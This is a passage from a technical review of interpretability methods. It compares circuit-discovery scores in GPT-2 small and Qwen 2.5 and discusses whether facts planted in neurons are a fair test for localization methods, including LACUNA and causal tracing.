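| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replaced prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Replaced prompt, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Replaced prompt, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

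Mean ablation did much worse than ablation with replaced prompts in GPT-2 small, but slightly better on the known circuit. The benchmark ablates with replaced prompts, which favours methods that do the same. Scoring methods against a known circuit avoids this bias, but one small artificial circuit is too little evidence for a general ranking.

The benchmark's second score measures how well circuits perform the task and can exceed 1. Patching each connection directly scored higher than the gradient estimate with averaged inputs in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85) but lower in Qwen 2.5 (1.21 against 1.63), so measuring each connection's effect more exactly doesn't always produce a better circuit. In the shared task, Arad and colleagues saw gains from combining several methods and from discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples.

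### Whether planted information resembles learned facts

Planted information may be easier to find than a natural fact. In Chang and colleagues' test, every method had higher recall when the researchers planted the information in a tenth as many neurons, even though guessing became ten times harder. They suggest this was because the information was more concentrated. A model learns a natural fact from many texts, while all its weights are changing, and may spread it much more widely.

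The answer key can also be wrong. Training may leave some of the chosen weights almost unused, so a method that correctly excludes them gets a lower score. The sentence on the Gamma variant also relies on information about viruses that the model had already learned, which is stored in weights outside the key.

Planting information can also make it unrealistically hard to locate. LACUNA scattered its information over individual weights in nearly every layer, so a method that picks whole layers could do little to narrow down the location. The near-chance scores measure where unlearning methods changed the model, and some of those methods never tried to locate anything, so the scores don't show that the planted information was impossible to find.

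Chang and colleagues' two tests, one with planted sentences and the other with text from pretraining, ranked the five methods in broadly the same order. This is the best evidence that results carry over from planted to naturally learned information, and it supports using planted information to choose between methods. However, a method with 80% recall on planted sentences may not find 80% of the neurons that hold a natural fact.

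None of these studies ran causal tracing on planted facts and checked whether the peak fell in the layers where the facts were planted. Researchers could plant one set of facts in early MLP layers, another in middle layers and a third in late layers, mixing in ordinary text during training, and then trace all three. If the peak stayed in the middle layers for every set, it would reflect how the model processes a subject's name rather than where it stores the facts.
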